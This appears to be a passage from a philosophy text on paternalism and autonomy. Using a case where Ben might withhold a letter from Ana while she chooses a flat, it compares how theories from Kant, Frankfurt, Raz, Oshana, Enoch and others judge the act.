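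If Ben aims directly at Ana's autonomy, he is pursuing something she may not want. He might take her to five flats so that she gets practice at choosing, even though the second suited her perfectly. If he aims at what she wants, such as a dry flat near her sister, her autonomy can still limit what he does, because he must not choose the flat for her. This fits Kant's advice to benefit people according to their own idea of happiness.

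Lillehammer allows for exceptions, since people do think about their autonomy when someone threatens it or when they doubt their own ability to choose. A person with constant panic attacks may hand some decisions to somebody else and value autonomy highly in doing so. Ana has both reasons to think about her autonomy, and Ben can aim at it directly if she has made it one of her own goals.

Lillehammer also distinguishes *choice autonomy* (freedom from coercion over a range of options) from *agent autonomy* (governing oneself through reflection and planning). Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast while the Sirens sang, briefly gave up some choice autonomy to protect his agent autonomy. But the two do not always compete. One reason to respect the choices of someone who can't yet govern herself well is that making those choices may help her learn to do so.

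### Ben and the letter

Whether Ben could make Ana more autonomous by keeping the letter depends on what autonomy is and on whether he acts on his own initiative or at her request. Suppose that at their first meeting, before any letter came, she had said, "If he writes, keep it until I've signed a lease."

| What autonomy requires | Ben decides by himself | Ana asked him beforehand |
|---|---|---|
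| Minimal free agency | Falls, because she loses a real option | Falls while the letter is in the drawer, although she used her agency to arrange it |
| Acting on desires she accepts (Frankfurt) | May rise, if guilt she rejects would have moved her | More likely to rise, since her request suggests that she rejects the guilt |
| Competence | She reasons from a false picture and gets no practice at refusing | She practises planning around a weakness she knows about |
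| Independence from manipulation (Raz) | Falls | Intact, if Ben did not press her to ask |
| Power over her own life (Oshana) | Falls, because Ben has taken some of it | Depends on whether she can call the arrangement off |
| Having the say (Enoch) | Falls | Kept, as long as her request stands |
| Living by her deep commitments (Enoch) | May rise, if Ben is right about them | May rise, with less guesswork by Ben |

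A restriction always takes away some minimal free agency at the time, though it may protect more of it later. Whether it also increases fuller autonomy depends on the theory. Without Ana's agreement, the case for withholding the letter rests mainly on Frankfurt's theory and Enoch's idea of non-alienation. It also depends on Ben being right about which of her feelings she rejects, and he could mistake missing someone for guilt. He would do better to tell her the letter has come, say frankly that he thinks she would regret deciding this week, and ask whether she wants to read it now or after Thursday's viewing. This is the kind of confrontation Levy recommends, and it leaves the decision with her.

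If Ana asked Ben beforehand, he is carrying out a decision she made and does not have to guess what she would have agreed to. But her agreement covers only what she had in mind. Asking him to keep a letter does not allow him to turn away her sister, or to lie if Ana asks whether anything has come. Her agreement also counts for less if the idea was Ben's and she said "whatever you think".

The hardest case is when Ana changes her mind and asks for the letter on Wednesday. This may be a reversal like the blood-test patient's, in which case her earlier preference reflected what she wants over time. Or she may have learned something, perhaps that she hates living alone. We cannot tell from the discounting formula which preference is really hers. A short delay can help, because an impulse often passes and a considered change usually lasts. Ana might have agreed in advance to wait two days if she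 asked for the letter.

But the offer ends on Friday. If waiting two days would make her miss the deadline, Ben would be making the decision for her, which she probably did not foresee when she proposed the rule. He should remind her what she said and why, tell her about the deadline, and give her the letter if she still wants it.
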